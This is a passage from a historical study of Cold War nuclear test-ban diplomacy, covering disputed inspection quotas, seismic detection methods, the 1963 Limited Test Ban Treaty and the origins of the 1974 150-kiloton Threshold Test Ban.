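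The surviving American accounts describe two meetings in New York. The State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11* records the version that William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Geneva conference in March 1963. On 30 October, Dean spoke of "a small number" of inspections without giving a figure. On 7 November, he specified eight to ten inspections, along with eight to ten control posts staffed by Soviet personnel under international supervision. Afterwards a Soviet diplomat, Timerbaev, checked the figures with Dean's colleague Akalovsky and repeated "eight to ten" himself.

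Dean's letter matches Foster's account of the American offer but not of what Kuznetsov said. According to Foster's statement, Kuznetsov refused all inspections at both meetings. Dean wrote that Kuznetsov asked in October whether the Americans could accept two or three inspections, and in November read out a memorandum from Khrushchev demanding no more than two or three. Dean says he replied "emphatically no" the first time and called the number unacceptable the second.

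Timerbaev's check makes it unlikely that Dean offered two to four inspections on 7 November, although both accounts come from the American side and conflict on an important point. A misunderstanding could still have arisen in other ways. Dean did not define "small" at the first meeting. At the second, according to Foster, he suggested two control posts in the earthquake-free heartland of the Soviet Union and said that "very few inspections" might be needed there. A listener could have applied these figures to the whole country, but no document shows that this happened.

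The Soviets may also have heard a low number from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* gives an account by Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who had visited Moscow. Khrushchev sent him to see a man named Zhukov, who said Wiesner had told him two or three inspections would be enough and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy turned their offer down. The story passed from Zhukov to Cousins to Rusk, so it is weak evidence of what Wiesner said but better evidence of how the Soviets saw the exchange. Khrushchev thought he had already accepted the American terms, while Kennedy thought he had already cut his own number by about half.

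### Sealed stations

Automatic seismic stations looked like a way around the problem. Each would be a sealed, unstaffed instrument on Soviet soil, soon nicknamed a "black box", that recorded continuously. If the boxes were tamper-proof, the West would get trustworthy records from inside the country without the Soviets having to admit foreign operators.

The idea came from a Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting of scientists from both blocs, in London in September 1962. Accounts differ on who proposed it. In a letter to Kennedy later that month, Khrushchev (1962) credited two British scientists, Bullard and Penney. Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, also referred to their suggestions, but in December he wrote that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. Richards and Zavales attribute it to three American and three Soviet scientists. Kennedy pointed out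 that none of the Americans who signed the Pugwash statement was a seismologist or spoke for the government. Khrushchev's interest in the stations predates the Cuban crisis, although Richards and Zavales describe it as one of the crisis's results.

The Soviets wanted the boxes to replace inspections, and the Americans wanted both. Khrushchev offered three sites, but Kennedy objected that all of them lay outside the most active earthquake regions. He wrote that stations at those sites would help detect small events but would help less in identifying them, because most of the suspicious events that turned out to be earthquakes would come from the active regions. He wanted several stations around Kamchatka and Tashkent, perhaps with others in nearby Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan. On 7 January 1963, Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three sites.

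Foster then held private talks with two Soviet diplomats, Fedorenko and Tsarapkin. The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts ten meetings between 14 and 31 January, at which the two sides exchanged lists of possible sites and measurements of background noise. The Soviets also gave the Americans a list of 73 existing seismic stations and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, agreed to send data from them to an international centre. The Americans thought seven automatic stations might be enough, but the Soviets still offered three.

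The two governments' equipment proposals therefore differed by only a few stations, as in 1960. But they disagreed even about what to discuss first on inspections. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, Foster acknowledges that Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko wanted to keep "technical" matters out of the talks, but says he cannot judge the right number of inspections without discussing them. The Soviets ended the talks on 31 January.

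By April the American figure was seven. Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, told Khrushchev that the gap between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve", and mentioned an idea from neutral countries for a quota spread over several years. They also described a deadlock over procedure, in which Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first and the West wanted to settle first what an inspection would consist of. The order mattered because Dean had understood the Soviet offer to mean inspections by invitation, and if the Soviet government could decline to invite anyone, there might have been no inspections at all.

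### How many events each quota would have covered

VELA's estimate was 10 to 15 unidentified events a year at magnitude 4.75 or above. Seven inspections would have covered 47 to 70 percent of them, and three would have covered 20 to 30 percent. The Americans' earlier rule of inspecting one event in five would have required two or three inspections, which was what Khrushchev was offering.

But the Americans had dropped the 4.75 threshold, so inspectors would also have had to cover smaller events. VELA's revised count was about 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0, compared with 40 above 4.75. If the same proportion could not be identified, roughly 43 to 64 unidentified events would have remained each year, and probably more, since weaker signals are harder to identify. Inspecting one in five of those would have taken 9 to 13 inspections, close to the eight to ten that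 Dean had asked for.

| Inspections a year | Share of 10–15 unidentified events (magnitude 4.75 and above) | Share of 43–64 unidentified events (magnitude 4.0 and above) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | all | 31–47% |
| 12 | 80–100% | 19–28% |
| 10 | 67–100% | 16–23% |
| 8 | 53–80% | 13–19% |
| 7 | 47–70% | 11–16% |
| 3 | 20–30% | 5–7% |
| 2 | 13–20% | 3–5% |

The one-in-five rule could thus justify either side's number, depending on how small an explosion the inspectors were supposed to catch. Better seismometers could not settle that size, because it depended on a judgment about which secret tests would matter militarily.

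The percentages also understate the risk to a government that needed more than one test. Suppose three of 15 unidentified events in a year were secret explosions and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 52 percent chance of reaching at least one explosion, and seven would have an 88 percent chance. Inspectors would presumably do better by choosing the most suspicious events, although they might reach the right place and find nothing. But Dean told Kuznetsov that with only three inspections a year, the Americans would really have one, because they would never dare to use up the last and would face an argument whenever they wanted a second.

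Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both three and seven inspections as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Like the Office of Technology Assessment, she treats adequacy as a political question. In his summary, she argues that instruments limit what anyone can plausibly claim, that political actors decide within those limits how much risk to tolerate, and that some use real uncertainty to demand more than they need.

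The Soviet number fits this description well. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary and that he had agreed to two or three a year "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences". The American number had a technical starting point, since Dean could derive 12–20 from a count of events, but somebody had chosen the ratio. The Americans also did not publicly recalculate the quota when VELA changed the count. They lowered it from 12–20 to 8–10 and then to 7, which looks more like bargaining than calculation.

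### The Moscow talks

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the three governments would send senior negotiators to Moscow. *Big 3 OK A-Ban Talks In Moscow; U.S. Sets Moratorium on Tests* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 1963) reported that he also promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. That same month he told Macmillan about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk. Macmillan's reply, according to the State Department, discussed possible Soviet testing and how to limit the damage if the news leaked, but the mission went ahead.

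On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea, and for the first time he did not insist on an underground moratorium. American officials agreed to a partial ban the next day. Kennedy nevertheless told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to try for a complete ban first. When the talks opened on 15 July, the Americans tried to arrange for Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, to meet his Soviet counterparts. The Soviets replied that their seismologists were all out of Moscow or otherwise unavailable. Within a few days Harriman gave up on the complete ban, and the negotiators turned to the partial draft of August 1962, which they adopted almost unchanged.

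Richards and Zavales write that ministers signed the treaty on 25 July and again on 5 August, but the formal signature took place only on 5 August. Khrushchev (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, still called the text "an agreed draft treaty" in a letter he gave Harriman after the talks ended.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any nuclear explosion elsewhere that spreads radioactive debris beyond the territory of the state that set it off. It has no time limit, and a party can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests. It does not mention inspections, control posts or an international organisation. The parties assumed that each would watch the others with its own instruments.

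The debris clause suited a treaty without inspectors because it tied a violation to something other states could measure. They had to establish only that the bomb's debris had crossed a border, not how deep the bomb had been. An underground explosion that leaked without spreading debris abroad remained legal.

### Ratification and the four safeguards

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate and wanted more than that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, could have turned many senators against the treaty. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, listed four conditions for their support:

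- an extensive programme of underground tests to improve American weapons
- modern weapon laboratories with active research programmes
- facilities ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviets broke the treaty
- better American monitoring of foreign tests

Kennedy accepted all four. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC and favoured a test ban, later called this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

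The weapons laboratories were divided. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported the treaty on condition that the government commit to vigorous underground testing. John Foster, his counterpart at Livermore, urged senators to reject it, as did Edward Teller, who told them that ratifying it would give away the country's future safety. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

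The treaty took effect on 10 October 1963. Richards and Zavales give 11 October, but Khrushchev (1963) wrote to Kennedy on 10 October that the three governments had deposited their ratifications that day and that the treaty had come into force.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

Doubts about seismology were a real obstacle, because without unidentified events the West would have had little reason to ask for inspections. Carl Romney, whose 1959 estimate of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions had been far too high, told Congress in March 1963 that the proposed network would detect most explosions down to 1 kt in granite and 2 to 6 kt in tuff, but only down to 20 kt in alluvium. He added that decoupling could make a signal 200 times weaker. An American project to test decoupling with a nuclear explosion had not started digging its cavity by 1965, which suggests that decoupling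 would have been difficult for a secret tester too. In 1963, Congress had no such evidence to weigh against Romney's figure.

But the treaty's scope does not exactly match the limits of detection. Nitze's panel had warned that tests in outer space would be difficult to detect, and the treaty bans them anyway. In 1960 the United States had offered to ban space tests only as far as controls could reach. Three years later it accepted a complete ban in space with no agreed controls, while still refusing an underground ban without inspections. The American government was evidently willing to accept some undetectable cheating, depending on how much it thought a cheater would gain.

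The Soviets said they would not allow more inspections because inspectors might spy. In response, the Americans offered to accept any reasonable security measures on the inspectors' journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm where they were and search the agreed area. Kennedy recognised that a suspicious event might occur close to a sensitive military site and thought the two sides could reach an arrangement. The Soviet offer of two or three visits shows that concern for secrecy did not rule out all inspections. It does not show whether fear of spying was the main reason for the limit, because a government that wanted to keep testing underground would also have had reason to keep the number low.

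Kennedy probably lacked the votes in Congress for a complete ban. Richards and Zavales think Congress would not have supported one even if he had found a number of inspections that Khrushchev could accept. If they are right, the gap between three and seven inspections mattered less than it seemed to at the time. But the Senate's opposition came partly from the seismic dispute. Teller told a group of Republican congressmen in January 1963 that the Soviet terms amounted to a moratorium nobody could police, and Romney's testimony two months later gave the sceptics figures to cite.

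Of the reasons the treaty left out underground tests, the wish to keep testing is the one that better seismology could have done least to change. A partial ban ended the atmospheric tests that frightened the public but let the military keep the underground tests it most wanted. The Joint Chiefs made underground testing their first condition for supporting even a partial ban, and a complete ban could not have met that condition however well the detection network worked. Atmospheric tests had also become easier to give up because American strategy was moving away from massive retaliation towards striking Soviet weapon systems, which reduced the demand for very large warheads and the atmospheric tests needed to develop them.

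Uncertain detection made a complete ban hard to defend and gave its opponents their best argument. But it was probably not the only obstacle, because the two governments had narrowed their disagreement over the quota to four inspections and still settled for the partial ban within days of starting the Moscow talks.

### Fallout and underground testing after 1963

Public alarm about fallout peaked shortly before the treaty. Governments carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year, and that spring scientists warned that milk might need to be protected from radioactive iodine. The treaty dealt with fallout well. Another 113 countries had signed it by the end of 1963. France and China refused to sign and held further tests in the atmosphere, but France stopped in 1974 and China carried out the last such test in 1980.

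The treaty did little to slow weapons development. In the three decades after the early talks failed, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

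## Better seismology and the 150-kiloton limit, 1963 to 1974

The underground tests that stayed legal after 1963 gave seismologists a large number of explosions to study, which they had badly lacked in Geneva. By the late 1960s they could identify explosions down to the size the United States had asked for in 1963. In July 1974 the superpowers agreed on their first limit for underground tests, 150 kt, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

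### The worldwide network

In 1958 only a few tens of institutions worked on seismology. They kept paper records that outsiders rarely saw, and no single instrument could record both weak and strong signals. In the early 1960s the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built a network of standard seismographs for Project VELA, which made records from different countries comparable. Its stations, most of them outside the United States, recorded continuously in one format on photographic paper. They recorded earthquakes as well as explosions, which gave analysts the examples of ordinary earthquakes they needed. Geologists also used these records in developing the theory of plate tectonics.

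The network was still growing when it detected the first Soviet underground test, on 11 October 1961. Richards and Zavales report that six of its stations and one in Sweden recorded the explosion, which had a magnitude of about 4.8, and that analysts apparently recognised it as nuclear. Few people in the West knew about the test. Most supporters of a test ban thought the first Soviet underground test was the one the AEC announced in February 1962, and the 1961 explosion did not appear widely in lists of tests until the 1980s.

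### Comparing surface waves with body waves

Seismologists also needed a better test than first motion, which background noise often made impossible to read. Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who specialised in quarry blasts, noticed that explosions often produced a strong P-wave and no visible S-wave, a pattern he called the "lonesome P". But many nuclear explosions did produce S-waves, so this test was unreliable too.

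The method that worked compares Ms with mb. The P-waves used for mb vibrate about once a second, much faster than the surface waves used for Ms. A nuclear explosion pushes on the rock from one small spot for a fraction of a second, so most of its seismic energy goes into fast vibrations. An earthquake with equally strong P-waves comes from a fault that slips over a larger area and for longer, which produces much stronger slow vibrations. Sideways slip also generates surface waves more efficiently than an outward push does. An explosion therefore has a lower Ms than an earthquake with the same mb.

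In 1963 James Brune and his colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion with short-period waves of the same size. The seismologists Liebermann and Pomeroy then applied the standard magnitude scales to Longshot, an American test in the Aleutian Islands. Its surface-wave magnitude (Ms) was 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1, which corresponds to surface waves about 160 times larger. Liebermann and Pomeroy used the same comparison to identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear explosions.

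Longshot was an unusually clear case. In a 1971 study of Nevada, explosions and earthquakes differed by an average of 0.8 magnitude units, a factor of just over six. This still separated them reliably to below mb 4, and the two groups did not seem to merge at smaller sizes. The study was not released for several years.

With the worldwide network, seismologists could identify events of mb 4.5 or more almost anywhere in three steps:

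1. Locate the event. If it was more than 25 km out to sea, treat it as an earthquake.
2. Estimate its depth. If it was deeper than 30 km, treat it as an earthquake.
3. For the remaining events, compare Ms with mb.

According to a 1983 paper by Lynn Sykes and colleagues, which Richards and Zavales summarise, the first two steps settled 90 percent of events and the third settled the rest. Judging from the counts at magnitudes 3 and 4, the world has roughly 2,500 earthquakes of this size a year, so about 250 would have reached the third step. Below mb 4.5, an explosion's surface waves were often too weak to measure at distant stations, even when its P-waves were clear.

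Richards and Zavales conclude that this would have been good enough to monitor the ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75 that the United States proposed in 1960, although the network would have needed more stations in and around Eurasia.

### Salmon and Sterling

Comparing Ms with mb does not help if a tester decouples the explosion so well that stations cannot record it clearly. The United States had planned to dig a cavity for its nuclear test of decoupling, but instead used one made by an earlier nuclear explosion. In October 1964 it fired Salmon, a 5.3 kt device, deep inside a salt dome in Mississippi. The explosion left a stable cavity, and in December 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38 kt device, inside it.

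Sterling's signal was about 70 times weaker than the signal a tamped explosion of the same yield would have produced in the same salt, a reduction of about 1.85 magnitude units. The explosion, equal to 380 tons of TNT, produced a signal as strong as that of a tamped explosion of 5 or 6 tons. Albert Latter's factor of 300 was therefore about four times too high, and the Berkner Panel's tenfold reduction was much too low.

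Sterling was also an easy case for decoupling, because the device was small and the engineers did not have to hide the cavity. To get the same effect at the same depth, a tester has to enlarge the cavity in proportion to the yield. A 50 kt explosion would need a cavity with about 130 times the volume of Sterling's, and a 150 kt explosion would need nearly 400 times the volume. Blasting the cavity with another bomb would not keep the site secret, since Salmon, the explosion that created Sterling's cavity, had 14 times Sterling's yield.

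### What American officials thought they could verify

In February 1974 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's secretary of state and national security adviser, that Moscow would like some agreement on testing at that summer's summit. Before Kissinger visited Moscow in March, Jan Lodal of the National Security Council staff wrote a briefing titled *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*. He estimated that distant stations could detect and identify all but about 2 percent of events equivalent to more than 5 kilotons, which left about four unidentified events a year. He did not say which region he meant, but even if all four had been in the Soviet Union, the three inspections that Khrushchev offered in 1963 would have covered three of them.

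Lodal thought that cavities or soft soil might in theory raise the limit to 50 kt, though other means would also be more likely to detect a larger test. He wrote that secret tests below 5 kt could succeed but would mainly improve tactical warheads. He still saw problems in verifying a complete ban at small yields. He judged that the United States could verify a threshold treaty "with high confidence" if the limit were magnitude 4.5, which he equated with 5 to 50 kt depending on the hardness of the rock.

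A few days later Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, the State Department's counselor and a close adviser to Kissinger, compared three possible thresholds in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*.

| Threshold | Yields it would allow, by their estimate |
|---|---|
| magnitude 5.75 | about 140 kt in hard rock |
| magnitude 4.5 | 5 kt in hard rock to 50 kt in soft rock |
| magnitude 4.0 | 2 to 20 kt |

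Lodal and Sonnenfeldt called the whole idea of a threshold "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance", and wrote that a threshold of 5.75 would be "an international laughing matter" unless the two governments also committed to lowering it. They nevertheless advised Kissinger to suggest either no number or a very high one, such as 5.75, while the U.S. government finished studying the question and the agencies moved closer to agreement. The AEC, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any threshold because they feared it would lead to a complete ban, but they objected less to a high one.

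They also wrote that one attraction of a threshold was that the United States could set it to match both what it could verify with its own instruments and the testing it wished to continue. The next paragraph of the memorandum is still classified, so the published version does not show how they weighed these two aims.

### Who proposed 150 kilotons

The Soviet Union first proposed a complete ban on underground tests, with a moratorium while the two sides worked out the details. Under the proposal, either side could withdraw if other countries did not join. Kissinger told the National Security Council in June that the proposal was a manoeuvre against China, which was certain to continue testing, and that the United States had turned it down. The Soviets then suggested a threshold treaty.

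The Soviet version had two levels, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. Tests below about 5 to 10 kt would be unrestricted, larger tests would have an annual quota, and tests above an upper limit would be illegal. The Soviets had not named the upper limit, but they wanted it high enough to allow their peaceful nuclear explosions for projects such as digging canals and reservoirs.

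The lower level was close to what seismologists could identify, so this proposal would have restricted many more tests than the eventual treaty did. The Americans rejected the quota. Kissinger argued that they could not verify it, because a country could fire several devices at once, and that it would limit American tests. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected the lower level to create pressure to bring the upper one down to it.

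Roland Timerbaev, the Soviet diplomat who had checked Dean's inspection figures in 1962, helped negotiate the treaty text in Moscow. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons wanted permission for one or two explosions of more than a megaton, three or four of 500 kt, and more at lower yields, though he was no longer sure of the exact numbers. The American delegation would not discuss figures, and the Soviet diplomats realised that such a scheme would need stricter monitoring than their own government would accept. They also doubted that they could defend a megaton limit to the rest of the world. The two delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the threshold blank.

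The limits proposed in Washington were much lower. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the Defense Department and the AEC asked for a threshold of magnitude 5.8 and an annual quota of five tests. Under the later Nevada relation for wet tuff, magnitude 5.8 corresponds to about 210 kt. Kissinger then informed the agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974) that Nixon wanted a threshold of at least 100 kt. Shortly before the summit, Kissinger told the National Security Council that the government had set the figure "for now at 150 kilotons".

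In the part of the State Department minutes that is now public, nobody at that meeting argued for a higher figure. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, said the difference between 75 and 150 kt was not very great for the United States, which might even gain from a lower threshold. Iklé warned that people would see a high threshold as no limit at all. Nixon said he had never thought a test ban was "any damn good", but he expected Congress to restrain American weapons programmes anyway and wanted a treaty that would restrain Soviet ones.

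The Americans proposed a single threshold of 150 kt at the Moscow summit of 27 June to 3 July. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted it and called it "a big concession on our part". He dropped the lower threshold and suggested leaving out "details about water and sand", meaning the geological data the Americans wanted. He also asked for a commitment to reach a complete ban within a set period, perhaps four or five years. Kissinger was willing to keep negotiating but not to set a deadline.

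William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, told Timerbaev a more dramatic story ten years later. According to Timerbaev's diary, Hyland said the American military wanted 600 kt, Kissinger cut this to 200 and agreed on that figure with Gromyko, and Nixon then surprised the Soviets at the summit by insisting on 150. Gromyko objected until the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not in the room but thought the account fairly reliable.

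The American documents support the end of this story better than the beginning. The United States proposed 150 kt, and Brezhnev treated it as a concession. But the American position was already 150 kt before the summit, and the military's June request for magnitude 5.8 was far below 600 kt. The military may have asked for more earlier in the year, and Kissinger may have used 200 kt as an opening offer, but in either case Washington chose the final figure.

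### Why the limit began on 31 March 1976

The treaty's ban on tests above 150 kt took effect on 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty. The delay gave both governments time to finish testing larger warheads.

In his memorandum, Kissinger said that the ban should not begin before 1 January 1976 and ordered the AEC and the Defense Department to plan a programme that would complete all essential tests above 100 kt by then. The agencies wanted six more months. Schlesinger told the National Security Council that they could finish three warheads by 1 July 1976, though he called these "marginal items" whose value depended on what weapons the country decided it needed. Admiral Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled that the Soviets had rushed to complete their tests before the 1963 treaty and asked whether they were doing so again. Schlesinger replied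 that the United States planned to accelerate too, and that the AEC would concentrate on yields above the threshold.

According to a record of a conversation held at the Ford Library, Schlesinger said he had no problem with the treaty if the starting date could change. He said he could then "live with 75 kilotons even", and that 150 would give a margin of error. He valued a few more months of unrestricted testing more than a limit twice as high afterwards.

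It is less clear why the two sides chose 31 March. The date falls almost exactly halfway between 1 January and 1 July, which suggests a compromise between Kissinger's date and Schlesinger's. Britain, which was testing a new warhead called Super Antelope, also needed about two more years from March 1974, according to Lodal and Sonnenfeldt. But the American minutes from June mention only January and July, and Gromyko still referred to January, March and July as possible dates when he discussed peaceful explosions with Kissinger at the summit. None of these records gives a reason for choosing March.

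### Whether detection set the limit

If detection had determined the threshold, it should have been close to the yield of the smallest explosion seismologists could identify. The table converts magnitude 4.5 to yield and compares the result with 150 kt. The first three rows use magnitude-yield relations seismologists measured later, and the last two use Lodal's estimates from 1974.

| Basis for the conversion | Yield at magnitude 4.5 | 150 kt divided by that yield |
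|---|---|---|
| Nevada, wet tuff | 5.2 kt | 29 |
| Nevada, hard rock or below the water table | 4.0 kt | 38 |
| Balapan, Kazakhstan | 1.2 kt | 129 |
| Lodal, hard rock | 5 kt | 30 |
| Lodal, soft rock | 50 kt | 3 |

By the measured relations, the treaty's limit was roughly 30 to 130 times the size of the smallest explosion seismologists could identify. Lodal's most pessimistic estimate of that smallest size was still only a third of the limit. That estimate mattered little for the largest explosions because, as Lodal and Sonnenfeldt noted, the soft rock at Semipalatinsk was not deep enough to contain an explosion of about 140 kt. An explosion at the limit would register about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Balapan, and seismologists would easily recognise it.

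The difficulty of telling a 140 kt explosion from a 200 kt one did affect the negotiations. Kissinger told the National Security Council that American estimates of Soviet yields could be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two. He said a 500 kt limit would therefore be "essentially meaningless", because the Soviets might test at nearly a megaton without the Americans being able to prove a violation. This was a reason to choose a lower threshold, but it does not explain why the threshold had to be as high as 150 kt. If stations record both explosions clearly, uncertainty about the geology causes about the same percentage error at 50 kt as at 150 kt.

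A high threshold had some advantages for verification, which made the Americans more comfortable with 150 kt. Small bombs are easier to hide because a tester can fit them into more kinds of rock, including soft sediment that weakens the signal, and needs a smaller cavity to decouple them. Kissinger said that a high enough threshold would have no serious verification problems. But Lodal had already advised him that the United States could verify a threshold of magnitude 4.5 with high confidence, which implies that it could have verified a limit much lower than 150 kt.

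The difficulty of estimating yields had more influence on how the treaty expressed the limit. American officials had been discussing thresholds in magnitude, as they had in 1960, but by June they had decided that a yield threshold would be better if the Soviets supplied geological data. The change mattered more than they knew, because a limit at magnitude 5.75 would have allowed the United States more than three times the yield it allowed the Soviet Union at its main site, Semipalatinsk. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had equated that magnitude with about 140 kt at Semipalatinsk, but the relation later measured at Balapan, part of the site, gives 54 kt. The Nevada relation for wet tuff gives 182 kt. Soviet scientists knew their own yields and could have worked out the difference from published magnitudes, though no document shows that they did.

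Weapons programmes explain more of the American position than detection does. When Nixon set a minimum of 100 kt, he also ordered the completion of essential tests above it, and the argument over the starting date was about which warheads the laboratories could finish. The first warhead for the new Trident missile entered service in 1979 with a yield of 100 kt, the same as Nixon's minimum. Kissinger had asked in March how a threshold would affect that warhead, but the lines of Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's memorandum that probably answered him are still classified, so the match may be a coincidence.

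The threshold also did not stop the United States from deploying much larger warheads. Hafemeister's *Summing Up* lists the warheads the United States planned to keep after 2003. Ten types entered service after 1976, and six of these exceed 150 kt, including a 335 kt warhead for the Minuteman missile from 1980, a 475 kt warhead for Trident from 1988 and a 1.2-megaton bomb from 1983. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had expected that designers could improve such weapons and test some of the changes at reduced yields below the threshold. Laboratories could also have tested some of the designs at full yield before the deadline, but Hafemeister's list does not give test dates.

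Weapons needs do not fully explain the choice of 150 kt over 100 or 75. Schlesinger thought he could manage with 75, and he said that warheads no longer held back new weapons, for which accuracy and the design of delivery vehicles mattered more. The declassified documents contain no calculation that leads to 150. Officials may have started from the 100 kt minimum and allowed for error. Multiplying 100 kt by the lower of Kissinger's two uncertainty factors gives 150 kt, and Schlesinger described 150 as providing a margin of error, although he could have been referring to the yield of American tests rather than to estimates of Soviet ones. The public minutes omit five lines just before Kissinger remarks that Moorer and Schlesinger know "these requirements" better than he does.

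The Soviet side is harder to reconstruct, because the evidence consists of Timerbaev's recollections and American notes. Timerbaev says that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads, which greatly reduced the need for very large tests. He counts seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kt between 1969 and 1973. But he also describes Soviet ministries that still wanted megaton explosions. Brezhnev may have overruled them for the sake of détente, the relaxation of tension with the United States that he and Nixon wanted to demonstrate at the summit. Kosygin told Nixon, who was facing impeachment over Watergate, that an agreement would strengthen his position with the public.

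Nixon's government also did not have to justify the 150-kiloton limit in Senate ratification hearings that year. Kissinger told Gromyko at the summit that he would not seek the Senate's consent until the two sides had also agreed on peaceful nuclear explosions.

### What the treaty required

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, set the 150 kt limit. According to PNND's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, it also commits each party to keep the number of its tests to a minimum and to continue negotiating towards a complete ban. The treaty does not define "minimum" numerically, so that commitment restricted neither side in practice. The parties monitor each other by national technical means, promise not to interfere with those means, and consult if questions arise.

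A protocol deals with the problem of converting magnitude to yield. Each party may test weapons only at designated sites and has to give the other:

- the boundaries of each site and of the geologically distinct areas within it
- geological data for each area, such as the density of the rock, how much water it contains and the depth of the water table
- the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two past or future explosions in each area, for calibration
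- the coordinates of every later test, after it has taken place

The calibration explosions had to be as close to 150 kt as possible and at least 15 kt. Their true yields would let analysts correct the magnitude-yield relation for each area. Timerbaev notes that the governments had until then kept all this information about their test sites secret. But the parties were to exchange the data only when they exchanged ratifications, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. Both governments said they would respect the 150 kt limit in the meantime, so American analysts had to judge Soviet compliance without the promised yields. The US government soon began to suspect breaches.

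The two sides also had to allow for bombs that were more powerful than their designers predicted. The Soviets raised this problem in the spring of 1974, and the governments discussed it again that autumn and in early 1976. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but that either party could ask for consultations about them. The United States decided to test at design yields up to the full 150 kt, according to the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*. A US test could therefore exceed the limit by accident, and so could a Soviet one. This made the limit even harder for outside observers to check, because a seismic estimate slightly above 150 kt could reflect measurement error, an accident or cheating.

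### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The treaty left peaceful nuclear explosions to a separate agreement because Kissinger and Gromyko could not settle the issue at the summit. The explosive devices were essentially the same as weapons, so a country could disguise a large weapon test as an engineering project. These projects also took place away from the test sites, and Kissinger warned that estimates of their yields might be wrong by a factor of two to three. A second State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that he proposed having each side supply the device that the other would explode, and that he said he was serious.

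The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 28 May 1976 also limited each explosion to 150 kt, but allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1.5 megatons. When a group exceeded 150 kt in total, the other party could send observers to check that no single explosion had broken the limit, though they could not examine the device. Lodal's *Threshold Test Ban Progress*, written during the negotiations, reported that the Soviets had agreed to let observers make seismic measurements on site. The Soviet Union thus accepted American observers and instruments on its territory thirteen years after the talks over three or seven inspections had failed, though at explosions whose time and place it would choose.

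## Disputed yields and joint measurements, 1976 to 1990

From 31 March 1976 both superpowers said they were keeping their weapon tests to 150 kt or less. The threshold treaty allowed explosions, so an accuser had to prove that a test had been too large, whereas under a complete ban it would have been enough to prove that a test had taken place. Distant stations recorded the big Soviet tests so clearly that nobody mistook them for earthquakes, and the dispute shifted to how to convert their seismic magnitudes into kilotons. American analysts still did not have the yield data they had been promised for calibrating that conversion.

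### One magnitude, two yields

The relations that seismologists later published for the two main test sites show how large the disagreement could be. An explosion of 150 kt at Balapan, the part of Semipalatinsk that American sources call Shagan River, has a magnitude of

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log 150 = 6.08

An analyst who treats the same signal as a test in Nevada's wet tuff obtains

log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67

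which is a yield of about 470 kt. A test exactly at the limit would look three times too large. This is an illustration and not an official estimate, because American agencies had their own formulas and nobody published this Balapan relation until 1992.

Analysts allowed for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount, the bias correction, from the Soviet magnitude before they applied a Nevada relation. The estimate is very sensitive to the amount they choose. In the same illustration, a true 150 kt at Balapan gives these results:

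| Bias correction (magnitude units) | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| none | 470 kt |
| 0.2 | 260 kt |
| 0.3 | 200 kt |
| 0.35 | 170 kt |
| 0.4 | 150 kt |

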